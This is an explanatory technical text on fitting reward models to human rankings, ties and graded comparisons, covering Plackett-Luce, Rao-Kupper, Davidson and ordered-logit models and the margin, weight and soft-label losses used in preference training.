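An annotator ranking nine responses may well eliminate the worst ones first. We can model this as repeatedly choosing the worst remaining response, with each response's probability of being chosen proportional to one divided by its strength. This gives different ranking probabilities from the Plackett-Luce model, which repeatedly chooses the best remaining response.

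For the ranking B, A, C, a person choosing from the top picks B first (probability 0.245) and then A over C (0.881), which gives 0.216. A person choosing from the bottom picks C as the worst (0.665) and then A as worse than B (0.269), which gives 0.179.

| Ranking | Best first | Worst first |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| A, C, B | 0.179 | 0.216 |
| B, A, C | 0.216 | 0.179 |
| B, C, A | 0.029 | 0.066 |
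| C, A, B | 0.066 | 0.029 |
| C, B, A | 0.024 | 0.024 |

Both columns imply the same probability for every pair, so pairwise choices cannot distinguish the two models. The columns differ because Gumbel noise is asymmetric, with a long tail that points upwards in one model and downwards in the other.

If people rank from the worst response up and the developer fits the usual Plackett-Luce model, the estimated gap between B and C is 0.90 instead of 1, even with unlimited data. The gap between A and B stays very close to 1. The error is small, and the developer can prevent it with an annotation form that has people choose the best remaining response each time.

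Some rankings come from neither procedure. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* describes a method that builds a ranked list by inserting items one at a time with a binary search. The annotator compares each new item with one near the middle of the list, then with one near the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. The annotator never directly compares many of the pairs in the finished list. The method then trains the reward model on pairs from the list.

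### Splitting a ranking into pairs

A developer can avoid the Plackett-Luce formula by splitting each ranking into pairs and using the Bradley-Terry loss. Statisticians call this rank-breaking. The ranking A, B, C gives three pairs: A over B, A over C, and B over C. A ranking of four responses gives six pairs, as *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) illustrates.

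Pairs taken from the same ranking are not independent if they share a response. Someone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C. If the three pairs were judged separately, they would form a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A, 13% of the time, which is impossible in a ranking. In a ranking of nine responses, each of the 36 pairs shares a response with 14 others. The InstructGPT team split its rankings into pairs and dealt with overfitting by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step.

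When rankings follow Plackett-Luce, splitting them into pairs still leads to the right utilities, because each pair taken alone follows Bradley-Terry. The dependence between pairs affects the variance of the estimates but doesn't bias them. A developer who treats the pairs as independent will therefore calculate the wrong margins of error. Han and Xu show that the fitted utilities make each item's expected average rank equal to its observed average rank.

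Assuming that rankings follow Plackett-Luce and that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed, known features, Zhu and colleagues proved that both methods converge on the true reward as the number of rankings grows, and that the full likelihood has the smaller variance in large samples. Their error bound for a limited number of rankings is worse for the full likelihood, by a factor that grows with the square of the list's length, but they think this comes from a loose proof. In simulations with three features and 10 to 500 rankings, the full likelihood was more accurate than the other method as the number of rankings grew, and its advantage was larger for lists of nine than for lists of four.

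Han and Xu measured the difference by simulating about 5,800 rankings, each of three to six items from a pool of 200, and estimating one utility per item.

| Part of the ranking used | Typical standard deviation of an estimate | Rankings needed to match the full likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, full likelihood | 0.124 | 1 |
| All of it, split into pairs | 0.131 | 1.1 times as many |
| Top two places | 0.159 | 1.6 times as many |
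| Winner only | 0.220 | 3.1 times as many |

The last column is calculated from the squares of the standard deviations. Splitting the rankings into pairs loses little precision here, and it cut the time needed to compute the standard deviations from 48 seconds to 0.9. The full likelihood is quick to evaluate, but its theoretical variance requires a sum over every possible order. For this reason, Han and Xu used only the split pairs for a dataset of Hong Kong horse races with up to 14 runners.

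Splitting rankings into pairs is also more robust when the model is wrong. In the example with a copied response, the full likelihood put B ahead by 0.25, while pairs from the same rankings give a gap of zero. Pairs also recover the correct gaps from rankings made from the bottom up. Splitting requires a tenth more rankings, but this seems reasonable given the added robustness, at least until the developer has checked how annotators work.

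This holds only if the developer keeps all the pairs. Suppose the developer keeps only the top and bottom response from each ranking. A comes first and C last 20 times as often as the reverse, although A beats C only 7.4 times as often as it loses in a direct comparison. Treating the selected pairs as ordinary choices would therefore give an estimated gap between A and C of 3 instead of 2. Keeping only neighbours in the ranking would underestimate the gap between A and B, because A wins 69.7% of the cases in which they are adjacent, against 73.1% of direct comparisons.

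Theoretical results are mixed on how much it helps to rank more items. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) shows that ranking the top m items can be m times as efficient as naming only the winner. Han and Xu's simulation is consistent with this, as the winner-only method needs 1.9 times as many lists as the top-two method for the same precision. But Lee, Yi and Oh (2025), in *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, point out that earlier guarantees for reinforcement learning from rankings did not improve with ranking length and could get worse.

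People also find long lists hard to rank. Zhu and colleagues cite a recommendation to ask for preferences among no more than seven options, but some InstructGPT labelers had to rank more than that.

### Rankings from a vision-language model

Long rankings might suit an AI annotator better than a human one, because it doesn't get tired. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to open a drawer, close a door or press a button. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna ranked three, four or five pictures of the scene at a time by progress towards the goal. The rankings trained a reward model, which then trained the robot's control policy.

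The researchers trained reward models with the Plackett-Luce likelihood and, in separate runs, on rankings of the same length split into pairs. In two other methods, the annotator saw only two pictures at a time. The annotator chose the better picture directly in one method and wrote an analysis first in the other, RL-VLM-F. For every method, the researchers collected four judgements in each of 182 rounds. They repeated each run with five random seeds and tested every final policy on 20 attempts. The table gives the average success rates.

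| Method | Pictures per judgement | Drawer | Door | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 3 | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Plackett-Luce | 4 | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Plackett-Luce | 5 | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Split pairs | 3 | 83% | 44% | 36% |
| Split pairs | 4 | 84% | 52% | 45% |
| Split pairs | 5 | 89% | 47% | 7% |
| Direct pairwise choice | 2 | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F | 2 | 92% | 39% | 28% |
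| True reward | none | 86% | 100% | 88% |

Averaged over all tasks and list lengths, Plackett-Luce succeeded 52% of the time and split pairs 54%. They differed significantly only on the button task with five pictures (26% against 7%, p = 0.045), and that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.405). With five seeds and standard errors of up to 22 percentage points, the study could have missed a moderate advantage for either method.

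Katkuri and colleagues describe Plackett-Luce as competitive because at least one of three list lengths did well on each task. But picking the best length after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favor. Rankings also did not clearly beat an equal number of single pairwise choices, even though a ranking of five responses contains ten pairs.

The choice of pictures may matter more than the likelihood. In a smaller test on the drawer task, with one Plackett-Luce ranking of three pictures per round, the success rate was 27% with random pictures and 93% with pictures chosen to show different stages of the task. This test used only three seeds, but the gap is far larger than any between the two ways of fitting a ranking.

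### Partial rankings and ties

Annotators often rank only the best few responses. Plackett-Luce handles this by stopping the product of choice probabilities early. If someone picks the best two of nine in order, the likelihood has two factors, one for the choice from nine and one for the choice from the remaining eight. This assumes that the person considered all nine. If they stopped reading after five, the model wrongly treats the four unread responses as having lost to the two picked.

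A partial ranking can also be split into pairs. If the annotator ranks only the top two of nine responses, the developer gets 15 pairs, eight in which the first-place response beats each of the others and seven in which the second-place response beats each unranked one. The developer must leave out pairs of unranked responses, because the annotator did not order them.

Other partial answers are harder to fit. Suppose an annotator sorts nine responses into five good ones and four bad ones, without ordering either group. As *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (2016) explains, the exact likelihood is the sum of the probabilities of every full ranking consistent with the answer, and this example has 5! × 4! = 2,880 such rankings. Developers commonly split such answers into pairs to avoid this calculation.

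A tie differs from a missing order because the annotator has compared the responses and found them equal. Plackett-Luce gives ties zero probability. The robot study avoided ties by telling GPT-5.6 Luna to give a complete order even if the differences were subtle, which turns near-ties into strict preferences.

Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, instead let several items share first place. Each possible result has a weight, and its probability is that weight divided by the sum of all the weights. For an outright win, the weight is the item's strength. For a two-way tie, it is a constant δ₂ times the geometric mean of the two strengths (the square root of their product). For a three-way tie, it is a constant δ₃ times the cube root of the product of the three strengths, and larger ties follow the same pattern. The constants are estimated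 from how often ties occur.

Suppose δ₂ is 0.5 and δ₃ is 0.2. Two equally good responses then tie in 20% of direct comparisons. For A, B and C, the probability that A wins outright falls from 0.665 to 0.460, A and B share first place with probability 0.139, and all three tie with probability 0.034. The model extends to a full ranking by removing the winner or winners and applying the same rule to the remaining responses, so ties can occur at any place. Firth and colleagues note that the number of possible results grows quickly with the length of the list. For nine responses there are 511 at the first step alone, though their fitting method avoids adding up the weights directly.

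When the Davidson-Luce model is fitted, a tied win counts as half a win in a two-way tie and a third of a win in a three-way tie. When there is no tie, the odds between any two responses are the same as in Plackett-Luce, so the model keeps Luce's axiom. It therefore also keeps the problem of near-duplicates, even though annotators can now mark the copies as equal.

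## Ties and graded comparisons as ordered categories

Annotation forms for comparing two responses often include the answer "about the same". Bradley-Terry gives this answer a probability of zero, so developers who use it must either discard tied pairs or convert them into wins and losses, and both can distort the fitted utility gaps. Rao and Kupper (1967) and Davidson (1970) extended Bradley-Terry to treat the tie as a third outcome. Rao and Kupper's version leads directly to a model for graded comparisons such as "slightly better" and "much better".

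### Two models of a tie

Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive very small differences. A person compares the noisy utilities of A and B as in Bradley-Terry, but names a winner only if the noisy gap is larger than a threshold c. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, give the resulting formulas. If a and b are the strengths of the two responses (the exponentials of their utilities) and ν = exp(c), then

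P(A better) = a / (a + νb)

P(about the same) = (ν² − 1)ab / ((a + νb)(b + νa))

If we divide the numerator and denominator of the first formula by a, we get F(g − c), where F is the logistic function and g is the utility gap. This is the Bradley-Terry probability with the gap reduced by c.

The model is an ordinal regression with three categories. The noisy gap falls below −c (B is better), between −c and c (about the same) or above c (A is better). With logistic noise, this is called an ordered logit. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) identifies the Rao-Kupper model as an ordered logit with symmetric cut-points. With normal noise, the model is an ordered probit. Glenn and David had already extended Thurstone's model to ties in this way in 1960.

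Davidson started from Luce's choice axiom instead, and required the odds of A winning against B winning to stay equal to the ratio of their strengths when people can also declare a tie. His model is the Davidson-Luce model for two responses:

P(A better) = a / (a + b + δ√(ab))

P(about the same) = δ√(ab) / (a + b + δ√(ab))

Unlike Rao and Kupper's model, Davidson's satisfies Luce's axiom. For the wine-stain responses A and B, with a gap of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, Rao-Kupper gives probabilities of 0.622 that A is better, 0.195 that they are about the same and 0.182 that B is better. The odds of A winning against B winning are therefore 3.41 to 1, although the ratio of their strengths is 2.72. Arnaudo and colleagues explain the difference by showing that Davidson's model is equivalent to two separate decisions. The person first decides whether to name a winner, and is more likely to name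 one when the gap is wide, then picks the winner exactly as in Bradley-Terry. In the Rao-Kupper model, the threshold affects both decisions.

The two models also predict different tie rates for responses of unequal quality. In the table, δ is 0.65 so that both models predict the same tie rate for equally good responses.

| Utility gap | Ties under Rao-Kupper | Ties under Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.5% | 24.5% |
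| 1 | 19.5% | 22.3% |
| 2 | 10.7% | 17.4% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 7.9% |

A developer choosing between them could therefore count how many people call two responses the same even when one is clearly better.

### Dropping ties or forcing a choice

Developers often discard ties. Chen and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 team trained only on pairs where annotators marked one response as "better" or "significantly better". The HelpSteer2-Preference team also excluded pairs without a clear preference.

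If ties follow Davidson's model, dropping them does not bias the estimated gaps, because the remaining choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. Under the Rao-Kupper model, dropping them makes the gaps too wide. For A and B, the remaining choices favour A by 0.622 to 0.182, so a developer who fits Bradley-Terry to them estimates a gap of 1.23, the logarithm of this ratio, instead of 1. The inflation factor also varies with the gap. The gap of 2 between A and C becomes 2.38, which is less than the sum of the estimates for A over B and B over C (1.23 each). No set of utilities can reproduce all three figures, so Bradley-Terry is misspecified for these data.

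The other common solution is to count a tie as half a win for each response, as Chatbot Arena has done. On average, this is equivalent to having annotators toss a coin whenever they see no difference. Butler and Whelan say that it can work well for estimating strengths, though not for estimating the probabilities of outcomes. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, prove that if ties follow the Rao-Kupper model, counting them this way makes every nonzero gap in strength too narrow.

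| Treatment of ties | Fitted gap if ties follow Rao-Kupper | Fitted gap if ties follow Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Counted as half a win each | 0.94 | 0.75 |

The true gap is 1 throughout. The errors grow with the share of ties. Let t be the share of comparisons between equally good responses that end in a tie. For small gaps under Rao-Kupper, dropping the ties multiplies the estimated gap by 1 + t, and splitting them multiplies it by 1 − t². Under Davidson, splitting them multiplies it by 1 − t. If t is 40%, these factors are 1.4, 0.84 and 0.6.

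How ties are handled matters much less when there are few of them. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reanalyses a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities in pairs and expressed no preference in about 11% of their answers. When the utility of Stockholm, the least popular university, is set to zero, London's estimated utility is 0.982 if each tie counts as half a win for both universities and 0.998 in an ordered probit.

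Liu and colleagues also argue that ordinary preference datasets, which offer no tie option, contain this narrowing. Their proof assumes that annotators who would have declared a tie choose at random when forced to pick a winner. But in the threshold model, these annotators still have a small noisy utility gap with a sign. If they can sense that sign when pressed, they choose the response with the higher noisy utility, the choices follow Bradley-Terry, and the estimated utility gaps are unbiased. The argument depends on whether people who call two responses the same have no inclination either way. A developer could test this by first asking for a tie-or-winner judgement, then asking for a forced choice on the ties. If the forced choices split evenly even on pairs where one response usually wins among annotators who don't declare a tie, the assumption of random choice is right.

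### Tie models in preference training

Chen and colleagues tested both tie models in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. In DPO, a response's reward is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. The standard DPO loss applies the Bradley-Terry model to these rewards, so they could replace Bradley-Terry with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson model.

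A tied pair then pulls the gap towards zero, more strongly under Rao-Kupper than under Davidson. With a fitted gap of 1 and the parameters used above, the gradient of the loss for a tie has magnitude 0.44 under Rao-Kupper and 0.18 under Davidson.

Two experiments used translation into English, one from Chinese and one from French. For each source sentence, a 7-billion-parameter language model wrote 32 translations, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a pair with a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. A third experiment used summaries of Reddit posts, where a model already trained with DPO identified the tied pairs. The researchers assumed that equally good responses tie half the time, rather than estimating the tie parameters.

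Adding the tied pairs reduced performance in ordinary DPO, where the slightly better response was labelled as the winner, but not in the tie models. It also kept the trained models closer to the original ones, even in ordinary DPO. This makes sense because, if people are evenly divided about a pair, the best DPO solution leaves the relative likelihood of the two responses unchanged. The experiments thus support keeping ties as regularisation, but the ties were pairs with nearly equal machine scores, and people may call responses the same for other reasons.

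Liu and colleagues had open-source language models label ties in an existing preference dataset and found that fine-tuning with Rao-Kupper consistently beat fine-tuning with Bradley-Terry. They could not test the method on ties labeled by people because few datasets contain them. *TODO* (2024) also builds on Rao and Kupper's work to train language models on three-way preferences.

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used the Rao-Kupper model to compute rewards during training. A language model writes several moral arguments, a tournament compares them in pairs, and each argument's reward is its fitted utility minus a length penalty. A prior pulls all the utilities towards a neutral baseline, which keeps them finite when an argument wins or loses every comparison.

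### From three categories to five

More cut-points extend the threshold model to graded comparisons. Suppose the form has five answers, from "A is much worse" to "A is much better", separated by the cut-points c₁ to c₄. The probability that an answer falls in category k or below is F(cₖ − g), so

P(category k) = F(cₖ − g) − F(cₖ₋₁ − g)

with c₀ at minus infinity and c₅ at plus infinity. *Statistical inference for pairwise comparison models* (2024) calls this a cumulative link model and notes that Bradley-Terry, Rao-Kupper and Thurstone's model are all special cases.

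With cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 and a gap of 1 between A and B, the probabilities are as follows.

| Judgement of A against B | Interval for the noisy gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Much worse | below −2 | 0.047 |
| Slightly worse | −2 to −0.5 | 0.135 |
| About the same | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.195 |
| Slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 0.354 |
| Much better | above 2 | 0.269 |

An ordered probit with the same cut-points and a noise standard deviation of 1 gives probabilities of 0.001, 0.065, 0.242, 0.533 and 0.159. The extreme answers are rarer mainly because the noise is smaller.

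Merging the two "better" answers and the two "worse" answers recovers the Rao-Kupper example, so dropping the ties and fitting Bradley-Terry gives the same gap of 1.23. Discarding the "slightly" answers as well makes the error larger. The remaining answers, "much better" and "much worse", have probabilities of 0.269 and 0.047, which imply a gap of 1.74. A developer who keeps only strong preferences to get cleaner data should therefore expect exaggerated reward gaps.

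Keeping all five answers makes the estimate more precise. If the cut-points are known, 1,000 graded comparisons of A and B determine the gap about as precisely as 1,570 pairwise choices. This figure comes from the ratio of their Fisher information, the standard measure of how much an observation reveals about a parameter. Finer scales could add little, since even 1,000 direct observations of the noisy gap would be only as precise as about 1,700 choices.

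Grades also keep the fitted gap from growing too large. If the model scores A four units above B and a person says only that A is better, Bradley-Terry still widens the gap slightly, with a gradient of 0.02. If the person says "slightly better", the ordered logit narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.85, because a gap of 4 would usually produce "much better".

The adjacent-categories model, which Cattelan describes, also extends Davidson's model to more grades. It applies the logistic curve to the odds between neighbouring categories instead of to cumulative probabilities, and it reduces to Bradley-Terry with two categories and to Davidson's model with three. Its coefficients are easier to interpret because they describe the odds between two particular answers. The cumulative model is closer to the idea that people sense a noisy difference and report its size.

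### Learning the cut-points with the reward model

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, fit the ordered logit to the differences between a reward model's outputs and learn the cut-points jointly with the network's parameters. They use the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 comparisons, coded from −3 to 3, with 0 for pairs that are roughly equal or hard to judge.

The main loss is the negative log-likelihood. In the five-category example, the answer "slightly better" adds −log 0.354 = 1.04 to the loss, and "much worse" adds −log 0.047 = 3.05.

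They also tried the all-threshold loss, which Rennie and Srebro proposed in 2005. It treats a grade as a set of yes-or-no answers about whether the gap lies above each cut-point. "Slightly better" means the gap is above −2, −0.5 and 0.5 and below 2. Each of these four answers adds a logistic loss, which is small if the model's gap is well on the correct side of the cut-point. If the model's gap is 1, the losses are 0.05, 0.20, 0.47 and 0.31, for a total of 1.04.

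The two losses are almost equal here, but they differ widely when a grade contradicts the model. The answer "much worse" places the gap below all four cut-points, so the all-threshold loss is 6.04, twice the likelihood loss. Its gradient is 2.66, compared with 0.95 for the likelihood loss, so a careless click at the wrong end of the scale distorts the reward model more under the all-threshold loss.

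Afsharrad and colleagues present the all-threshold loss as a method without a probabilistic model. But if the graded answers follow an ordered logit, each yes-or-no answer on its own has the probability that its logistic loss assumes. With unlimited data, the loss then recovers the right gaps and cut-points. As when a ranking is split into pairs, the yes-or-no answers are dependent, but each is correctly modelled. The likelihood loss makes better use of limited data if the model is right.

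The cut-points must stay in order during training, because otherwise some categories would have negative probabilities. The paper keeps them in order by learning the logarithms of the distances between them. In the symmetric version, the first positive cut-point is exp(α₁), and each further one adds the exponential of another parameter. Cut-points of 0.5 and 2 correspond to α₁ = log 0.5 = −0.69 and α₂ = log 1.5 = 0.41. Exponentials are always positive, so the cut-points stay in order however gradient descent changes the parameters. Very negative parameters can cause numerical problems by making the distances almost zero. The paper also considers moving the cut-points directly and correcting their order after each step, but finds the exponentials more robust.

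### Why the cut-points can grow without limit

Suppose the reward model puts every gap in the training data in the interval that the annotator chose. Multiplying all the rewards and cut-points by the same number greater than 1 then keeps every gap in its interval and lowers the loss. For a single answer of "slightly better" at a gap of 1, with cut-points of 0.5 and 2 on either side, doubling everything lowers the likelihood loss from 1.04 to 0.49. Multiplying by 5 lowers it to 0.09, and by 10 to 0.007. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so there is no finite best solution. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for both losses. Bradley-Terry has the same problem when one response always wins, because the estimated gap is then infinite. Multiplying everything by 10 is equivalent to assuming that the noise is a tenth as large, and when no answer contradicts the model, assuming less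 noise always improves the fit.

The researchers therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared cut-points. A gap graded "slightly better" has to stay between two cut-points, so limiting the cut-points also limits the gap. They report that the cut-points stabilized with a suitable penalty and kept growing without one.

The paper also goes too far in saying that the penalty guarantees a finite solution. The category "much better" has no upper cut-point, so a wider gap between the two rewards always fits that answer better. If the network is flexible enough to widen the gaps for these pairs without disturbing the others, their rewards can still grow without limit. Developers may need to penalise the rewards as well or stop training early. On ordinary, noisy data, the penalty also pulls the cut-points below their best-fitting values, and the gaps tend to shrink with them.

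### Symmetric or free cut-points

"A is much better than B" and "B is much worse than A" are the same judgement. If swapping the two responses reverses the grade, the negative cut-points must be the same size as the positive ones. Afsharrad and colleagues prove this for the ordered logit. Imposing this symmetry halves the number of cut-points to learn, from six to three on a seven-point scale.

The paper suggests that free cut-points could capture psychological asymmetries, such as a greater readiness to criticise strongly than to praise strongly. But every comparison praises one response and criticises the other, so this asymmetry could appear only if people treat the first response differently from the second. If they simply favour the first response, all the cut-points shift by the same amount. For example, multiplying the first response's strength by 1.2 is equivalent to lowering every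 cut-point by 0.18, so −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2 become −2.18, −0.68, 0.32 and 1.82. A model with symmetric cut-points and one extra parameter for position could represent this shift without freeing every cut-point.

With the likelihood loss, symmetric cut-points gave the higher overall score in 10 of the 12 combinations of training dataset, base model and benchmark. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as evidence that human preferences are symmetric. But the benchmarks measure only whether the reward model scores the right response higher, and asymmetric cut-points add only three parameters to a network with billions. A direct test would compare how often annotators give each grade when the same pairs appear in both orders.

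### Shared cut-points and constant noise

Ordered models usually assume that every annotator uses the same cut-points on every prompt and that the noise is always the same size. The next table shows how the grades for A and B change when one of these assumptions fails. The last column gives the gap a developer would estimate with the original cut-points.

| Situation | Much worse | Slightly worse | About the same | Slightly better | Much better | Estimated gap |
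|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions hold, gap of 1 | 0.047 | 0.135 | 0.195 | 0.354 | 0.269 | 1.00 |
| Cut-points twice as far from zero | 0.007 | 0.113 | 0.381 | 0.453 | 0.047 | 0.54 |
| Noise twice as large | 0.182 | 0.138 | 0.117 | 0.185 | 0.378 | 0.85 |

A cautious annotator, whose cut-points are twice as far from zero, rarely says "much better", so the model underestimates the gap in quality by almost half. Pairwise choices from the same annotator would give the correct gap, because caution about saying "much better" doesn't change which response they prefer.

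When judgements are noisier, graded comparisons have the advantage instead. Pairwise choices would give an estimated gap of 0.5, while the grades give 0.85. This is because extra noise produces more extreme answers in both directions, whereas a smaller true gap would produce more answers near the middle. If the cut-points are the same everywhere, graded comparisons therefore offer some protection against prompts that are unusually hard to judge, and a model could estimate the noise for each kind of prompt.

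Chatbot comparisons suggest that a single threshold for ties is too simple. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted the Rao-Kupper and Davidson models to Chatbot Arena votes. With one tie parameter for all pairs of chatbots, the errors for ties exceeded 10%. They then let the parameter vary by pair, computing it from a few numbers for each chatbot instead of fitting a separate parameter for every pair. This reduced the error by a factor of about 100.

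*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) reports that voters declare a tie in 44% of comparisons between two versions of the same chatbot, against 35% for unrelated chatbots. Closeness in overall quality does not seem to explain this difference, because it persists in most groups of pairs with similar score gaps. When voters pick a winner between two versions of the same chatbot, they are also more consistent than the score gap predicts, by a factor of 1.37 if ties are dropped and 1.21 if they are kept and fitted with Davidson's model. If Davidson's model were correct, the two estimates should agree apart from sampling error. The 95% interval for the larger estimate runs from 1.20 to 1.76, so chance could explain the gap between them, but a single tie parameter that underestimates the tie rate between related chatbots would also produce it.

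Ties also depend on the prompt. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 prompts from arena votes. Ties were 37% more likely than average on the easiest prompts and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. But across all 106,000 votes, the gap between the two chatbots' ratings barely affected the probability of a tie. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by a relative 0.5% to 3%, depending on the rating system.

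These findings are a bigger problem for leaderboards than for reward models. A leaderboard gives each chatbot one score, so it must treat a tie on an easy question as evidence that the chatbots are equally good. A reward model scores individual responses, and if two very different chatbots both give the correct capital of France, the utility gap between their responses is small. The same cut-points could therefore produce ties on both easy and hard prompts. Separate cut-points are needed only if people use "about the same" differently for equal gaps, which the arena data can't establish.

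Statisticians can relax the assumption in several ways. Cattelan describes models in which the cut-points depend on the judge's characteristics or vary randomly between judges, and others that sort judges into groups with different cut-points and utilities. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026) recommends cumulative link mixed models, which add random effects to account for repeated judgements by the same person. A random effect that only shifts a judge's answers up or down would capture a habit of favouring the first response, but not caution, which moves the cut-points apart. For HelpSteer3, whose two vendors' annotators used the grades very differently, a developer could start with separate cut-points for each vendor. Estimating cut-points for individual annotators requires a dataset that records who gave each grade, not just averages over several annotators.

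## Margins, weights and soft labels: shortcuts for strength of preference

According to Lambert, most developers who collect graded comparisons train only on which response won. Those who do use the grades usually keep the Bradley-Terry loss and add a fixed number for each grade, instead of fitting an ordered logit.

There are three common ways to do this. Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) subtracts a margin from the reward difference, with a larger margin for a stronger preference. In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues multiply the loss by a weight. Gunter and colleagues at Apple (2024) replace the label "won" with a soft label, a probability below 1 that the preferred response is better. The table gives typical constants from Afsharrad and colleagues. As before, d is the reward of the preferred response minus that of the other.

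| Change | Loss for one pair | Much better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin m | log(1 + exp(−(d − m))) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Weight w | w log(1 + exp(−d)) | 3 | 2 | 1 | not used |
| Soft label p | p log(1 + exp(−d)) + (1 − p) log(1 + exp(d)) | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

Afsharrad and colleagues object that these losses come with no account of how people choose a grade, and that developers have to pick the constants by hand. The choice of loss matters because the three losses give very different utility gaps on the same data. Suppose many people grade A against B as in the five-category example, with cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and the developer drops the ties.

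| Loss | Fitted gap when the true gap is 1 | Fitted gap when the true gap is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, grades ignored | 1.23 | 2.38 |
| Margins of 0.5 and 2 | 2.22 | 3.90 |
| Weights of 1 and 2 | 1.36 | 2.64 |
| Soft labels of 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.81 | 1.49 |

### Margins

In the ordered logit, F(d − m) is the probability that the noisy gap is above m. Using a margin of 2 for "better" therefore means interpreting that grade as "the noisy gap was above 2". The grade has a lower cut-point but no upper one, so even the answer "slightly better" pushes the two rewards further apart, however far apart they already are.

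The margin loss also doesn't correspond to any probability model of the grades. Four grades in each direction make eight possible answers, and their probabilities should add up to 1 at every gap. With the Llama 2 margins, the eight values of F(d − m) add up to 1.87 at a gap of 0 and 3.57 at a gap of 4. Since the total rises with the gap, training can lower the loss by making gaps wider than the data support. This is why the fitted gap in the example is 2.22 even though the margins equal the true lower cut-points.

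The experiments in *Llama 2* fit this analysis. The margin made the reward model more accurate on pairs with a clear difference in quality, but it also pushed the rewards towards two extremes. Both effects were stronger with a larger margin. Lambert notes that the Llama 3 team removed the margin after seeing diminishing improvements at scale.

Some developers take the margin from ratings instead. If the preferred response is rated 5 and the other 2, the margin is 3. *UltraFeedback* (2023), which introduced a dataset of responses scored by GPT-4, uses the absolute difference between the two scores as the margin. This equates one step on the rating form with one unit of the logistic noise, although the two have no natural connection. A developer could at least multiply the rating difference by a constant tuned on held-out choices.

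### Weights

Wang and colleagues describe their weighted loss as a form of repeated sampling. One judgement of "much better" counts as much as three judgements of "slightly better". A higher grade pushes the reward gap up harder but sets no target for it, so a single judgement still pushes the gap towards infinity.

The weights change a pair's best-fitting gap because they depend on the answer. Giving every judgement of the pair the same extra weight would make the pair count for more in training without changing the gap. People who prefer A say "much better" more often than people who prefer B, so doubling the weight of that grade adds more to A's side. In the example, A's side has a total weight of 0.354 + 2 × 0.269 = 0.89 and B's side has 0.135 + 2 × 0.047 = 0.23, which gives a gap of 1.36. Much of the excess comes from dropping the ties. On a form with no tie option, where the middle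 cut-point is at zero, the same weights give a gap of 1.15.

Wang and colleagues argue that weighting makes training more robust, because annotators make fewer mistakes when one response is much better. But when they do make such a mistake, weighting increases the damage. If an annotator marks the wrong response as "much better" and the model scores that response three units below the other, the gradient is 2.86 with the weighted loss and 1.00 with the margin loss.

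They also criticise the margin loss for being high on some correct predictions. When the model scores the preferred response one unit higher and the label is "much better", the loss is 2.13 with a margin, 0.94 with a weight and 0.31 in plain Bradley-Terry. They suggest that this could push the model away from its correct prediction. But the gradient of the margin loss still widens the gap in favour of the preferred response, as the other two do, so any harm would have to come through parameters shared with other pairs. A better argument for weights is that they outperformed margins in Wang and colleagues' tests on human grades. Wang and colleagues used weights again for HelpSteer3-Preference.

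### Soft labels

With a soft label p, the loss is lowest where the logistic function of the reward difference equals p. Labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 correspond to gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These targets are finite even when only one person has judged the pair, which prevents the gap from growing without bound, as it can under plain Bradley-Terry. If the model scores A four units above B and the label is "slightly better" (0.75), the soft-label loss narrows the gap with a gradient of 0.23, while the margin and weighted losses would both widen it a little.

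The same property limits the target gap between two responses to 2.94, even if one is a careful answer and the other is gibberish. Equal probability steps between grades also add unequal amounts to the gap. Moving from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 1.21, while moving from 0.65 to 0.75 adds only 0.48.

When several people judge a pair, the fitted probability is the average of their soft labels. In the example, that average is 0.69 without the ties, which gives a gap of 0.81 instead of 1. The gap shrinks because disagreement between annotators already moves the average towards one half, and softening each annotator's label moves it further.

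### The unbiasedness condition

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, state when soft labels give the right answer. The developer turns each grade into a number Z between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for "same" and 1 for "A is better". The condition is that, for every pair, the average of Z equals z, the share of the population that would choose A over B. For pairwise choices, this is the usual assumption that a randomly selected person chooses A with probability z.

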